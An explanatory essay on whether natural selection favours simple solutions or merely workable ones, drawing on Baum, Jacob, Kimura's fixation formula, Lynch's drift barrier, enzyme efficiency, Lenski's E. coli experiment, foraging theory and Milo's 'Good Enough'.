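# Does natural selection favour simple solutions, or only ones that work well enough?

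## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common in a population because their carriers leave more offspring than others. Charles Darwin set it out in 1859 to explain how living things come to fit their surroundings without a designer. Biologists broadly agree on how it works, but they and the psychologists and computer scientists who borrow from them agree much less on whether it tends to reach short, economical solutions or whatever works, however complicated. People who study intelligence have joined the dispute because natural selection produced the human brain. If the brain grew from a short recipe, that would suggest that a short recipe for intelligence exists.

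Eric Baum, a physicist who moved into machine learning, defends the economical view in *What is Thought?* (Baum, 2004). He argues that the world has a compact underlying structure and that the mind is an evolved program that exploits it. Machine learning theory shows that a short program fitting enough examples of a concept will usually get new examples right as well. From this, he conjectures that evolution did something similar on a vast scale and arrived at a program too small to be a mere list of answers. In his account, the genome is the program's compact source code, and the brain is the result of running it.

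The French geneticist François Jacob gave the classic statement of the opposing view. In *Evolution and Tinkering*, Jacob (1977) likened selection to a tinkerer who makes something workable out of string, bits of wood and old cardboard, rather than an engineer who works to a plan with materials prepared for the purpose. The psychologist Gary Marcus applies the same idea to the human mind, which he calls a kluge, an engineers' word for "a clumsy or inelegant yet surprisingly effective solution to a problem". His main example of a kluge is the air filter that the ground crew of Apollo 13 devised in 1970 from a plastic bag, a cardboard box, duct tape and a sock. The standard biological example is the giant panda's "thumb". *God, Gould, and the Panda's Thumb* quotes the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's explanation that the panda's true thumb had become too specialised for another role to turn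 into a grasping digit, so the animal strips bamboo with an enlarged wrist bone, which is clumsy but works.

Neither side bases its argument on a count of neat solutions and kluges. Baum calls his central claim a hypothesis, and Jacob chose his examples because they illustrate tinkering. Even a long list of kluges can't establish how often evolution produces something neat.

### How natural selection works

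Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differential reproduction. Members of a population differ because copying errors (mutations) change their genes and sex reshuffles them. Offspring resemble their parents. Some variants leave more offspring than others because every organism has to draw matter and energy from its surroundings, and some do it better. When all three conditions hold, the mix of variants changes from one generation to the next. The process doesn't require DNA, and programmers also use it in genetic algorithms. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution’s Speed* (2018) describes how they treat random candidate solutions to a problem as organisms, with features written in a code that plays the part of genes.

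The essay *An Alien God* describes the driving force of evolution as a correlation between how genes build organisms and how many copies of those genes are in the next generation. This correlation has no goal, and nothing in the process judges that an animal would benefit from a rattle on its tail and then arranges for one. Selection therefore doesn't favour a neat mechanism over a messy one if both lead to the same number of offspring.

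Selection is also limited by its lack of foresight. A variant that will become useful only in a thousand generations can spread today only by luck. Jacob gives the example of the lung, which he took from the biologist Ernst Mayr. Certain freshwater fish in stagnant pools swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the gullet. A larger wall absorbed more oxygen, so pouches in the gullet were an advantage and grew, and over a long time they became lungs. Each enlargement was favoured because it helped the fish absorb oxygen at the time, and the lung still shows signs of having started as part of the gullet.

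Jacob thought selection does more than remove bad mutations. He argued that over millions of generations it also combines mutations into coherent patterns, producing new organs and species. He and Baum disagree about how tidy those patterns are.

In population genetics, the *fitness* of a type is its expected number of surviving offspring relative to its competitors. Because fitness is an expected value, a well-adapted animal killed by lightning still had high fitness. The *selection coefficient*, *s*, is the proportional advantage or disadvantage of a variant. If carriers leave on average 101 surviving offspring for every 100 that their rivals leave, *s* is 0.01. Luck aside, the ratio of carriers to rivals then grows by a factor of 1 + *s* in each generation. For the variant to go from 1% of the population to 99%, this ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, which takes about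 920 generations at *s* = 0.01 and about 9,200 at *s* = 0.001.

Chance nearly always has some effect on how common a variant becomes. This effect is called *genetic drift*, and it is stronger in small populations for the same reason that short runs of coin tosses stray further from half heads. Suppose two equally fit types each make up half of a population of 100, and the next generation is drawn at random from it. Each type's share will typically change by about five percentage points. In a population of 10,000, it will typically change by about half a percentage point.

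Real populations fluctuate in number, and some of their members never breed, so a headcount is a poor measure of how much drift they undergo. Geneticists instead use the *effective population size* (*Ne*), which is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift as the real one. A population that numbers 1,000, then 1,000 again, then 10 has about as much drift over those three generations as one that stays at 29, because most of the drift happens in the generation of 10. *Fixation* is the spread of a variant until every member of the population carries it. Selection or drift alone can cause fixation, which is one reason why a feature's presence in every member of a species does not prove that it is useful.

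### What "simple" can mean

Selection acts on the form and behaviour of organisms, while mutation changes their genes. The *genotype–phenotype map* is the rule by which a genetic sequence produces form and behaviour. The map can be very uneven, in that a small genetic change can have a large effect. *Project to Build Programs that Understand* (Baum, 2008) mentions that changing a single letter of a fruit fly's genome can give the fly a complete second pair of wings in place of its halteres, the small stalks it uses to balance.

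"Simple" can describe a gene sequence, the body that grows from it, or the working parts of that body. Much of the dispute mixes up these three meanings.

"Simple" can mean that a genome or program is short. Baum's example is computer chess, where a few lines of code set up a search through possible moves and a way of scoring positions. It can also mean that a form or behaviour has a short description. A honeycomb, for example, is one hexagonal cell repeated. A mechanism can also be simple because it has few parts. Among the kinds of eye that Jacob lists, the pinhole eye is simple in this way, since it is little more than light-sensitive cells behind a small opening, with no lens.

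The idea of a short description has an exact form. The *description length* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, its Kolmogorov complexity. Fix a programming language *U*, write *U*(*p*) for the output of program *p* and |*p*| for the length of *p*; then

*K*(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* }.

A million digits that alternate 0 and 1 have a very small *K*, because "print 01 half a million times" produces them. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Changing the description language changes *K* by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. No procedure can compute *K* for every object, so researchers run a compression program and measure the length of the output. This can overestimate *K*, sometimes badly, but never underestimate it. For example, an ordinary compressor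 detects no pattern in the digits of pi, though a short program can print any number of them.

With this definition it is easy to see how a long program can go with a simple output. Take a program of ten thousand lines, nearly all of which calculate quantities that later lines discard, and whose last line prints a row of zeros. The program is long and the string is about as simple as strings get. The reverse can't happen in the strict sense, since whatever a short program prints has, by definition, a short description. It can certainly look intricate, however. Baum's best illustration is the limb. A human engineer might specify the bones, muscles, nerves and blood vessels separately, at enormous length. The genome has no such separate plans. The bones grow out in a concisely specified way, muscle cells attach themselves to the bones and expand with use, nerves grow until they reach muscles,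 and blood vessels extend towards tissue that is short of oxygen. The result fills anatomy textbooks. (The strict inequality applies only if we count everything the process draws on, and a genome draws on a living cell and on its surroundings as well as on its own letters.)

A mechanism with many parts can still have behaviour that is easy to describe. Marcus recalls the cartoonist Rube Goldberg's pencil sharpener, in which a kite lifts a door, moths escape, a cage rises and a freed woodpecker gnaws the pencil. "It sharpens pencils" describes the behaviour completely. Blood clotting, which Jacob discusses, is a real example. Its outcome is easy to state, but it involves about ten proteins, each of which activates the next by cutting it at a specific point. Some of the fragments also take part in other chains of reactions, where they have different functions.

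Something with a great many components can also have a short definition. The online essay *Is general intelligence simple?* uses "compact" only for a problem-solver that isn't an assembly of many narrow ones. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. According to the essay, AIXI is not compact, even though it may appear to have a low Kolmogorov complexity.

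The two positions are closer than they first seem, because each side has a different sense of "simple" in mind. Baum's claim is about the length of the genome, while Jacob and Marcus are mostly talking about mechanisms. Baum also thinks the program of the mind contains many ingeniously crafted modules, any one of which might take a doctoral dissertation to work out. A short genome could grow a brain full of odd parts, so finding such a brain would not refute either side. The two sides do disagree about how well the parts fit together. Baum expects modules that capture real concepts and that the mind can reuse from one problem to the next. Jacob compared the human brain, with its new cortex on top of older structures, to a horse cart with a jet engine.

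### Good enough, or better than the rest

People who say that evolution settles for what is good enough are using the idea of *satisficing*, which comes from the study of human decisions. It means accepting the first option that meets a threshold instead of seeking the best one. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon introduced the word in a 1956 paper in *Psychological Review*. Economic theory at the time described people as comparing all their options and taking the best. Simon asked how simple the mechanisms of choice could be and still account for the adaptive behaviour we observe.

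His model organism needs only food, which lies in scattered heaps, and it can see only a short way ahead. It wanders at random until it sees a heap, then goes there and eats. Its chances of survival depend on how densely the food is spread, how far it can see and how long it can last between meals. If these are favourable, the organism does well without ever comparing heaps.

Satisficing describes an animal's choices better than it describes natural selection, because selection has no threshold for what is good enough. It favours whichever existing variants leave more offspring than their rivals. A satisficer that accepts any shelter scoring 10 or more will stop at the first 10, even if there is an 11 nearby. But if every member of a population scores 10 and a higher score means more offspring, a new variant that scores 11 tends to replace the old one, however adequate the old one was. In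 a population where everyone scores 3, a variant that scores 4 will tend to spread, even if 4 is poor by any outside standard.

A population will dwindle if its members leave, on average, fewer than one surviving offspring each (counting one parent per offspring), so extinction sets something like a threshold. But that threshold applies to the whole population, and a better variant within the population can still replace a clumsy mechanism that works. The fact that the mechanism works is therefore not enough to explain why it persists. Either no better variant arose, or the better variant was lost by chance, or the difference was too small for selection to overcome drift.

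### Three ways to get simplicity

Objects with short descriptions are rare. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than *n* − *k* digits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a description more than *k* digits shorter than itself. For *k* = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand. If evolved forms are simple much more often than forms drawn at random from all possible forms, there must be a cause, and there are at least three candidates.

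Selection may favour simple variants, either because they take fewer resources to build or run, or because the best solution to a problem happens to be simple. For example, a sphere has the least surface area for its volume, and one number is enough to describe it. Dingle's *Fitness, Optima, and Simplicity* explores the second possibility, building on mathematical work that connects optima with simplicity. On this account, more complex variants do arise but leave fewer offspring.

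Mutation may produce simple forms more often than complex ones, even before selection acts. Suppose a 20-character program prints a particular text of 1,000 characters. Someone typing at random on a keyboard of 50 keys has a 1 in 50²⁰ chance of typing the program, which is tiny but far greater than the 1 in 50¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of typing the text itself. If genes work at all like programs, random changes to them will produce forms with short descriptions more often than others. Simple forms would then be common even where complex ones are just as fit, because the complex ones would hardly ever arise.

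Alternatively, limited resources may force solutions to be simple. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the fact that the genome can hold the brain's wiring diagram only in compressed form. A longer specification might be no worse for the animal and might arise by mutation no less often, but the genome has no room for it. The test would be to relax the limit and see whether the specification grows.

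More than one of these could be at work in the same organism, and they need not produce the same kind of simplicity. For instance, we can infer little about how many parts a body has from a tight limit on its genome. Baum's account also needs one of them to explain how the genome became concise. He points out that in a concisely coded genome, a sizable fraction of random mutations lead to something functional, which makes later evolution faster. But selection can't act on benefits to future generations, so this advantage can't explain why the genome became concise unless lineages with concise genomes outlasted the others.

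## Why selection stops short of the best solution

Most improvements disappear by chance soon after they arise. A new mutation starts out in one individual, which may die young or, in a sexual species, pass on its other copy of the gene. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, considers a mutation that gives its carriers on average 3% more offspring than non-carriers, a large advantage for a mutation. It has only a 6% chance of spreading through the population. In a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million bases in each generation, the same mutation may take a hundred generations to appear again. On these figures, it takes about 1,700 generations on average for the mutation to arise in an individual from which it will spread, and roughly 900 more for it to reach everyone.

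Improvements that need two mutations evolve even more slowly. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to carriers of mutation A. While 1% of the population carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. A clumsy mechanism can last a long time because the mutations needed for a better one have never spread in the right order.

Even when a better variant appears, its advantage may be very small, and the smaller the advantage, the more the outcome depends on luck. The phrase "good enough" is right in that selection can fail to favour a slightly better variant, but this happens because the difference is too small, not because the existing variant has reached some threshold of quality. Selection can fail to separate two nearly equal variants whether both are excellent or both are poor, just as a kitchen scale that reads to the nearest gram can't separate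 two letters that differ by a tenth of a gram, whether they weigh five grams or fifty.

### The chance that a mutation becomes fixed

The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out how fine the resolution is. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, treats the frequency of a variant as a quantity that selection pushes in one direction while chance jostles it in both. The population is diploid, meaning that each individual has two copies of every gene, so *N* individuals have 2*N* copies between them. Each copy of the variant changes its carrier's fitness by a proportion *s*. If the variant has frequency *x*, selection changes *x* by *sx*(1 − *x*) per generation on average, and drift adds a variance of *x*(1 − *x*)/(2*N*). Write *u*(*x*) for the probability that the variant eventually becomes fixed. Then

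½ · [*x*(1 − *x*)/(2*N*)] · *u*″ + *sx*(1 − *x*) · *u*′ = 0.

The factor *x*(1 − *x*) cancels, because selection and drift weaken together when a variant is very rare or nearly universal. That leaves *u*″ = −4*Ns* · *u*′. A variant with frequency 0 has no chance of fixation and one with frequency 1 is already fixed, so the solution is

*u*(*x*) = (1 − e^(−4*Nsx*)) / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*)).

A new mutation is one copy among 2*N*, so *x* is 1/(2*N*). If the number of breeding individuals equals the effective population size, its probability of fixation is

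(1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−4*Ne*·*s*)).

As *s* approaches zero, this probability approaches 1/(2*Ne*), the chance that any one ticket wins a lottery with 2*Ne* tickets. For a clear advantage in a large population, it is close to 2*s*, which gives the 6% above.

The formula also applies to harmful mutations. If a useless complication, such as an extra step in a chemical pathway, left its carriers with one fewer offspring in every 100,000, *s* would be −0.00001.

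| Effective population size | 4*Ne*·*s* | Chance of fixation relative to a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.04 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | −0.4 | 0.81 |
| 100,000 | −4 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | −40 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 100,000,000 | −4,000 | practically zero |

In a population with an effective size of 10,000, the complication becomes fixed about 0.8 times as often as a change that has no effect on fitness. In one with an effective size of 100 million, it practically never becomes fixed, even though it is equally useless there.

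The same formula shows that, at an effective size of 10,000, a mutation that removes the complication (*s* = +0.00001) becomes fixed about 1.2 times as often as a neutral one. That makes it only about 1.5 times as likely to become fixed as a mutation that adds the complication. If mutations that add the complication arise more than 1.5 times as often as mutations that remove it, the population will have it most of the time, even though selection opposes it. At an effective size of 100,000, additions would have to be about 55 times as common as removals for the same to happen.

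The strength of selection relative to chance depends on the product of the effective population size (*Ne*) and the selection coefficient (*s*). Johri, Pouyet and Charlesworth (2026), in *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations*, trace this principle to a paper by the geneticist Alan Robertson. Researchers use it to save computing time by simulating a population a hundred times smaller than the real one and multiplying the selection coefficients by a hundred. The actual number of individuals also matters, because a new mutation starts as one copy among all those present. If the effective size is a tenth of the actual number, a mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 0.6% chance of spreading through the whole population, instead of 6%.

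### The drift barrier

The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch used this limit to explain how well adapted organisms can become. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* (Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes, 2022) states that selection cannot remove a harmful variant unless its disadvantage exceeds the power of drift, which is 1/*Ne* in a haploid population (one gene copy per individual) and half that in a diploid one. Lynch and his colleagues call this limit the drift barrier. According to the drift-barrier hypothesis, selection stops refining a trait once the advantage of the next available improvement falls below the limit. The barrier is gradual, because by Kimura's formula a mutation whose disadvantage is exactly at the limit still becomes fixed about 0.3 times as often as a neutral one.

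Mutation rates give the best-known test. More mutations do harm than good, so an organism would on balance be better off with none. The geneticist Alfred Sturtevant, who first asked why mutations happen at all, speculated that organisms may be unable to prevent them. Lynch answers that a gene variant that causes a few extra errors per generation does too little harm for selection to remove it from a small population. Larger populations should therefore copy their DNA more accurately, and on the broadest scale they do. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate per base per generation is 100 to 1,000 times lower in single-celled eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), which have huge effective populations, than in vertebrates, which have much smaller ones. *Wanted* (Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues, 2026) cites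 a correlation across all cellular life in which effective population size accounts for about 80% of the variation in mutation rates.

The pattern is much less clear among animals. De Manuel and colleagues collected estimates from families with sequenced genomes and found that nearly all species have between about one and ten mutations per billion bases per generation, although their generation times differ a thousandfold. They doubt that the drift barrier explains the differences within mammals, or even within vertebrates, where effective population sizes vary less. A refinement by Zhu and colleagues may explain why the rates are so similar. Some variants cause extra mutations per year, not per generation. Long-lived species tend to have small effective populations and so more drift, but such a variant also does more harm in them because more mutations build up before reproduction. These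 two effects could roughly cancel if the amount of DNA in which mutations do harm is similar across animals. That may be roughly true, since the number of bases in exons (the stretches that include the code for proteins) varies only about twofold.

A rival explanation is that better repair may slow a cell down or use energy. The best mutation rate would then be above zero, and even an enormous population would settle at that rate. Both explanations allow the machinery to work more accurately than it usually does, and human tissues show that it can. In men, the cells that give rise to sperm accumulate point mutations about ten times more slowly than neurons do, although both have the same genome.

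Weinreich and colleagues consider populations that are not yet well adapted. In a new environment, some mutations are improvements, and a variant that raises the mutation rate can spread along with the good mutations it produces. This happens often in laboratory microbes that reproduce without sex, because the variant stays attached to the improvement. Sex soon separates the two. In populations of moderate size, they still expect a drift barrier, because most mutations are harmful and, as population size increases, selection against a variant that causes them is the first effect to overcome drift. Above some critical size, however, selection could favour less accurate copying, the reverse of what the drift barrier predicts.

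Lynch and his co-authors extended the idea to growth. In data on 934 species and varieties, they found that among eukaryotes that eat other organisms or their products, maximum growth per unit of mass falls as body mass increases, with an exponent of about −0.2. Physical theories based on surface area or on the branching of supply networks predict a steeper fall, with exponents between −0.25 and −0.33. The authors propose that larger organisms have smaller effective populations and so accumulate more mutations that slightly slow growth. Among bacteria, the largest species grow fastest, and the authors think selection has brought their growth close to the limit set by their ribosomes, the cell's protein factories. This evidence is weaker than that from mutation rates, because the failure of two kinds of physical theory doesn't establish a third explanation. The authors also accept that other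 constraints may play a part.

### Diminishing returns

How soon a trait reaches the drift barrier depends on how quickly the benefit of further improvement shrinks. Hartl, Dykhuizen and Dean worked this out for enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells, in *Limits of Adaptation* (1985). A cell benefits from a pathway's flux, the rate at which the pathway makes its product. The more active an enzyme already is, the less a further increase in its activity adds to the flux, because other steps in the pathway also limit it.

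Suppose fitness is proportional to flux, and flux is proportional to *a*/(*a* + 1), where *a* is the enzyme's activity in units chosen so that *a* = 1 gives half the maximum flux. Doubling *a* from 1 to 2 raises fitness by a third. Doubling it from 100 to 200 raises fitness by only 0.5%, and doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 by 0.005%, which is the drift barrier for a diploid population with an effective size of 10,000. Few mutations double an enzyme's activity, and for one that increases it by 1%, the gain falls to the barrier when *a* is only about 200. Flux is then at 99.5% of its maximum, so the population has nearly all the fitness it could get from this enzyme, even though an enzyme many times faster might be chemically possible.

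Hartl and his co-authors concluded that long-continued selection creates conditions in which small changes to an enzyme no longer matter. They supported this with direct measurements of flux, studies of fruit flies with defective enzyme genes, and competitions between strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They also listed exceptions, such as enzymes that work best at one particular level of activity. A change of environment can expose an enzyme to selection again by making its reaction the bottleneck.

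The bottleneck can also move without any change of environment. In the simulations in *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance*, fitness depended on the flux through a whole pathway, and Kimura's formula gave the probability that each mutation would become fixed. Different enzymes limited the flux at different times. Spare capacity in one part of a pathway can therefore be temporary, even while the whole pathway works about as well as before.

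Most enzymes are far less efficient than physics allows, although textbooks tend to feature the few that come close to the limit. An enzyme can't work faster than its target molecules drift into it, which limits its efficiency to roughly 10⁸ to 10⁹ per second per unit of concentration (one mole per litre). In *The Moderately Efficient Enzyme*, Bar-Even and colleagues (2011) collected published measurements for several thousand enzymes. The typical enzyme in their collection has an efficiency of about 10⁵, a thousand to ten thousand times below the limit.

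Weak selection explains part of this gap. Enzymes in central metabolism, which supply the whole cell with energy and building blocks, are on average about 30 times faster than those in secondary metabolism, which make substances such as pigments and poisons. We would expect central enzymes to be faster if selection on them is stronger. But Bar-Even and colleagues also found that chemistry matters, because small molecules give an enzyme less to bind to. The gap to the ceiling is therefore an upper bound on how much selection could still improve enzymes.

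### How many genotypes do the job

Kimura's formula describes the fate of a single mutation. Over very long periods, mutations change a gene back and forth between better and worse versions, and a population spends some share of its time with each. In *The Application of Statistical Physics to Evolutionary Biology*, Sella and Hirsh (2005) derived this share for populations in which mutations are rare enough to arise and become fixed or lost one at a time. If mutation alone would make every genotype equally common, the share of time that a haploid population spends with a genotype of fitness *f* is proportional to *f* raised to a power of about 2*Ne*.

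The same rule applies in physics. A gas at low temperature settles into its lowest-energy state, but at a higher temperature it spends most of its time in states of middling energy because there are so many more of them. In evolution, high fitness corresponds to low energy and a small population to high temperature. Sella and Hirsh showed that populations tend to maximise the average logarithm of fitness plus about 1/(2*Ne*) times the entropy, a measure of how many genotypes the population ranges over. Entropy therefore counts for more in smaller populations.

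Suppose a mechanism depends on 100 places in the genome, each of which can be right or faulty. One genotype has no faults, but 100 have one fault, 4,950 have two and 161,700 have three. If each fault reduces fitness by 0.01%, and mutation creates and repairs faults at the same rate, a haploid population with an effective size of 1,000 will have on average about 45 faults, compared with 50 without selection. With an effective size of 10,000 it will have about 12, and with 100,000 practically none. The population with 12 faults is only about 0.12% less fit than a perfect one, but it will almost never be perfect, because it keeps acquiring new faults while repairing others.

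Lynch and Menor (2025), in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*, reach a nearly identical formula for traits that many genes affect, such as size, and examine how far the population's average will lie from the best value. If mutation alone would also produce the best value, the average wanders around it, and the typical distance shrinks with the square root of the population size, so a population a hundred times larger stays about ten times closer. Otherwise mutation steadily pulls the average to one side. This effect can be especially strong when the best value is at or near the extreme of what mutation can produce, and a mechanism with no superfluous parts is such an extreme.

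These results describe a final balance that real populations may never reach. At a mutation rate of one per hundred million bases per generation, a given base in a given lineage mutates about once every hundred million generations, and environments rarely stay the same for that long. The count of genotypes favours whichever solutions the most genotypes produce, whether those solutions are simple or complex.

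### Bacteria that keep improving

Large populations should therefore keep improving long after they work well, and Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with *E. coli* tests this. Lenski started twelve populations from the same strain in 1988. Each lives in a flask of liquid with a little glucose for food. Every day a researcher moves 1% of the liquid into a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over six to seven generations before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations the team freezes a sample, which they can later revive to compete against its descendants in the same flask.

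The team measures fitness as a ratio of growth rates in these competitions. A value of 1.7 means that the evolved bacteria double 1.7 times in the time their ancestors take to double once. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, compared two curves for fitness over the first 50,000 generations. One levels off towards a maximum. The other is a power law, in which fitness after *t* generations equals (*bt* + 1)^*a*, so it rises ever more slowly but has no maximum. The power law fitted better. When they fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted the remaining 30,000 better. On their fitted power law, fitness is about 1.37 after 5,000 generations and about 1.70 after 50,000. Lenski and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained Fitness Gains and Variability in Fitness Trajectories*, added 10,000 generations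 and again found no plateau.

The bacteria in this experiment kept improving even though their ancestors already survived in the flasks, the environment hardly changes from day to day, and there are no predators. One population even began to feed on citrate, another ingredient of the liquid. If selection stopped at "good enough", it should have stopped early on. The curve slows as it would under diminishing returns. Wiser and his co-authors derived the power law from a model that assumes each beneficial mutation makes the next one less beneficial, and different beneficial mutations compete instead of combining, because the bacteria reproduce without sex. Several populations also evolved much higher mutation rates, as Weinreich and colleagues would expect of asexual microbes in a new environment.

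The power law can't hold forever, because no cell can divide infinitely fast. The fitted curve gives a fitness of about 4.7 after 2.5 billion generations, so a real maximum could lie far above anything the experiment will reach in a human lifetime. The result also depends on population size. Each flask holds hundreds of millions of cells by the end of the day and several million after each transfer, so drift is weak, and a mutation that raises fitness by a ten-thousandth can still spread. In a mammal with an effective population of 10,000, mutations with benefits that small would spread or disappear mostly by chance.

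### Do foraging animals satisfice?

Behavioural ecologists also dispute whether "good enough" describes the choices animals make during their lives, the kind of choice for which Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing". The standard optimising model is Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, from 1976. It assumes that an animal feeds in patches, that each patch yields less the longer the animal stays, and that travel between patches takes time. To get the most food per hour overall, the animal should leave a patch when its current rate of intake falls to the average rate for the whole habitat, including travel time.

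Animals often depart from this prediction, usually by staying too long. Ward (1992) argued in *The Role of Satisficing in Foraging Theory* that biologists should take satisficing seriously as an alternative, in which an animal may stop adjusting its behaviour once it has enough food. Nonacs and Dill (1993) replied in *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?* that it is not a real alternative. One problem is that almost any behaviour counts as satisficing if the researcher can choose the threshold afterwards. Another is that food is only one contribution to fitness, so an animal that passes up food may be avoiding a hawk rather than settling for enough.

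Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, made the satisficing view more precise by modelling an animal that does not know how much other patches will yield. The animal needs a minimum intake and chooses the length of stay that secures it even if its expectations are badly wrong. It stays in a patch longer than Charnov's theorem predicts, as real animals tend to do. Nonacs (2001), in *State Dependent Behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, explained long stays without satisficing, as the best policy for an animal that also has to weigh hunger and danger. Long stays fit both accounts, so observing them doesn't show which is right.

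An animal that stays too long in a food patch may lose little food. Suppose a patch yields 100*t*/(*t* + 10) seeds in *t* minutes and the next patch is ten minutes away. The best stay is ten minutes, which gives 2.5 seeds per minute overall. Staying fifteen minutes, 50% too long, gives 2.4, only 4% less. If that reduced the number of offspring by just 0.1%, however, the loss would still be 20 times the drift barrier for a diploid population with an effective size of 10,000. Drift is therefore unlikely to explain a general habit of staying too long. Either the long stay has some benefit that the model omits, or no heritable variant with better timing has arisen.

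The two sides also disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. The best policy in Charnov's model is a threshold rule. The animal leaves a patch when its intake falls below a certain level, and it can do this without comparing patches.

### Milo's case for mediocrity

In *Good Enough* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Milo applies the idea of "good enough" to evolution as a whole, arguing that nature tolerates excess and mediocrity. He thinks Darwin misled biologists by comparing natural selection to a breeder who picks the best stock. Milo proposes replacing natural selection with "natural elimination", which removes only "the lethal and the luckless" (quoted in Bernhardt-Radu, 2023, *Daniel S. Milo, Good Enough*). He accepts that selection perfected the basics of life long ago, such as metabolism, the copying of DNA and the general plan of the body. In his view, these now form a safety net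 above which organisms can vary more or less freely.

Reviewers disagreed sharply about Milo's *Good Enough*. David Barash, writing in the *Wall Street Journal*, could not recall "so ill-informed a treatment of evolution" from so prestigious a publisher (quoted in the complete review's *Good Enough*). The praise selected by the publisher includes comments from two biologists, Marc Kirschner, who found Milo a persuasive analyst, and Nicolas Gompel, who wrote that he tells biologists "what they already know but never confess". Radick (2019), in *So many free lunches*, thinks the theory is less radical than Milo claims, since Darwin accepted that some traits are not adaptive. Radick also points out that selection will occur even where food is plentiful, if some individuals inherit a tendency to leave more offspring than others.

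Population genetics supports Radick on this point and shows that Milo's threshold is far too high. Milo holds that a trait can persist as long as it does not kill. By Kimura's formula, in a population with an effective size of 10,000, a mutation that reduces offspring by 0.1% becomes fixed about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ times as often as a neutral one, although no naturalist would notice its effect. The drift barrier in that population is a disadvantage of 0.005%, which is 20,000 times smaller than a lethal one. Milo is right that luck largely decides what happens to mutations below the barrier. Harmful variants above it can also persist, but they stay rare and mutation keeps reintroducing them.

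Milo's main evidence against optimisation is variation. Humans have between 210,332 and 2,702,079 nephrons, the filtering units of the kidney, and he considers so wide a range incompatible with optimisation. Radick replies that biologists have long expected a bell-shaped spread of variation even under strong selection. Part of the spread may also not be heritable, in which case selection can't reduce it. Diminishing returns could also explain the range. People who donate a kidney lose half their nephrons and most live normally, so beyond a certain number an extra nephron probably adds very little to fitness. Milo's description is fair in this case, but selection would act again on people with few enough nephrons to lower their fitness. Bar-Even's finding that central enzymes are faster than secondary ones also gives some support to Milo's distinction between perfected basics and looser extras,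 though even the central enzymes fall well short of the physical limit.

His boldest example is the human brain. As Radick summarises it, Milo holds that our ancestors acquired their oversized brains by chance, and that these brains nearly drove them extinct before people learned to imagine and plan for the future. But the disadvantages he lists, such as dangerous births, a huge demand for energy and years of helpless childhood, make chance a poor explanation. Geneticists usually put the long-term effective size of the human population at around 10,000. If each of many small increases in brain size had reduced fitness by even 0.1% overall, drift would practically never have fixed one of them, let alone a long series. The increases must have brought benefits that at least offset their disadvantages, or have been side effects of other changes that brought such benefits. Kimura's formula does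 not identify those benefits or establish whether they included intelligence.

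## When a shorter genome is an advantage

A genome with few bases is simple in one sense, whatever kind of body the organism has. Every cell copies its DNA before it divides, and each extra base takes energy, materials and time. Selection can keep a genome short only where the resulting loss of fitness exceeds the drift barrier, and the effect of the same stretch of DNA can be far above that barrier in one organism and far below it in another.

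### The energy cost of DNA

Cells power most of their chemistry with ATP, a small molecule that releases energy when it breaks down, so it is a convenient unit for measuring energy use. In *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, Lynch and Marinov (2015) estimated how much ATP a cell uses to copy a gene, transcribe it into RNA and translate it into protein. Lynch updated the figures in a textbook chapter, *The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022). In a bacterium, each extra base pair takes about 100 ATP, because the cell has to make two nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA), which take about 50 ATP each. Animals, plants and yeasts also wrap their DNA around proteins called histones, which raises the total to about 290 ATP, or about 580 in a diploid cell, which has two copies of the genome.

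A typical bacterium spends about 30 billion ATP on building a new cell. An insertion of 1,000 base pairs costs 100,000 of these, about three millionths of the total, and the cell takes that much longer to divide. Multiplying by ln 2 (about 0.69) turns this fraction into a selective disadvantage of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. In larger cells the same insertion costs more ATP but a smaller share of the budget:

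| Cell | Cost of 1,000 extra base pairs (ATP) | Cost of building the cell (ATP) | Selective disadvantage | Drift barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 100,000 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Yeast (haploid) | 290,000 | 3 × 10¹² | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ |
| Animal cell | 580,000 | 8 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The barriers assume effective population sizes of 100 million for the bacterium, one million to 100 million for the yeast, and 10,000 to one million for the animal. In the bacterium, the disadvantage is about 200 times the drift barrier, so selection will nearly always remove the insertion. In the animal, it is at most a hundredth of the barrier, so chance determines whether the insertion spreads or is lost. On these figures, selection can act against an insertion of even ten base pairs in bacteria, but not against one of 100,000 base pairs in a population with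 an effective size of 10,000, like ours.

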